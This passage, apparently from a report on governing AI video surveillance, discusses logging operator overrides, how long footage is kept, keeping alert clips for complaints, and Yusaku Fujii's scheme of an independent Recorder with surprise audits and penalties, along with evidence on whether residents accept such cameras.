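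No settled standard covers all of this yet. *VAP Framework* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, calls for tamper-evident storage and for logs that identify who overrode a system. It mentions an international standard on AI logging that is still in development. An organisation that follows this approach should log acceptances as carefully as overrides. If the logs name only the employees who disagree with the software, agreeing becomes the safer choice for an employee.

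### How long to keep it

Privacy rules and promises often require organisations to delete video quickly. RATP kept the trial's video for 24 hours. Arakawa, a district of Tokyo, uses 33 cameras to search for missing children and older people and keeps the footage for seven days, the Indonesian outlet JawaPos reports in *Tokyo Uji Kamera AI Pengenal Wajah, Tapi Malah Picu Kekhawatiran soal Privasi* (2026). Mito planned to delete its footage after 30 days. Under all three limits, the footage would be gone by the time someone complained about a wrongful stop five weeks later.

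Keeping only the clips attached to alerts would reduce this conflict. At SNCF, where up to 300 cameras produced about 28 alerts a day, keeping 20 seconds of video per alert would add up to less than ten minutes a day. At the Cannes festival, the same rule would have kept about 207 hours of video, or 4% of everything the 17 cameras filmed over 13 days. A system with fewer false alerts can therefore keep good records with less intrusion.

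These clips would mostly show people who had done nothing wrong, because most alerts are false. Someone whom the software mistook for a shoplifter might want the shop to keep the clip as proof, or to delete it. One solution is to delete each clip after a fixed complaint period unless there is a dispute. When the organisation stopped someone, it would have to tell them about the alert, because people can't challenge an alert they don't know about.

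### Spot audits

Good records still need an outsider to check them. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a system of unannounced audits that Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has designed for streets where cameras can follow people continuously. A city runs its own AI, but any output leaving the system must pass through a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. The city first declares which cameras it used, for what period and for what purpose. The Recorder checks this declaration against the legal rules and enters its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger.

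The Recorder has no access to the content, which protects privacy but prevents it from detecting a false declaration. A city could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. To catch this, auditors make surprise checks that compare the declaration with what the city released. The ledger records who made the request, and that person can face administrative or criminal penalties and public exposure.

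Fujii's principle is that the expected penalty should exceed the expected gain from misuse. If auditors check one release in 50 and always recognise misuse, a misuse worth €1,000 to the offender needs a penalty of more than €50,000. He doesn't propose a single audit rate or penalty for every case. Someone who bypasses the firewall leaves no entry to audit, so catching them depends on ordinary security. *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which applies the scheme to self-driving cars, also includes rewards for whistleblowers, who might report what the ledger misses. The organisations under scrutiny could still gain influence over the Recorder, and the system would enforce a discriminatory rule as strictly as a fair one.

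The scheme is better suited to deliberate misuse than to mistakes in checking alerts. An operator who overlooks a person on a railway track hasn't weighed the benefits of doing so, and operators might respond to a heavy penalty by accepting every alert. Auditors could still use surprise visits to review a random sample of alerts, and report the results for the organisation instead of punishing individuals.

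There is little evidence that residents would accept such a system. In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. According to Zorz, residents gave positive opinions, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed their behaviour. Fujii himself counts people as accepting the cameras only if they say they do, their reason is that they have benefited or come to no harm, and they haven't changed their routes, what they look up, what they say or which gatherings they attend.

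He expects little avoidance if the controls work, and wants to test this with anonymous surveys. General approval may also hide local opposition. DCU's *Balancing privacy and trust*, which is about video traffic sensors, warns that people in a city can broadly support the technology and still strongly resist a particular installation.
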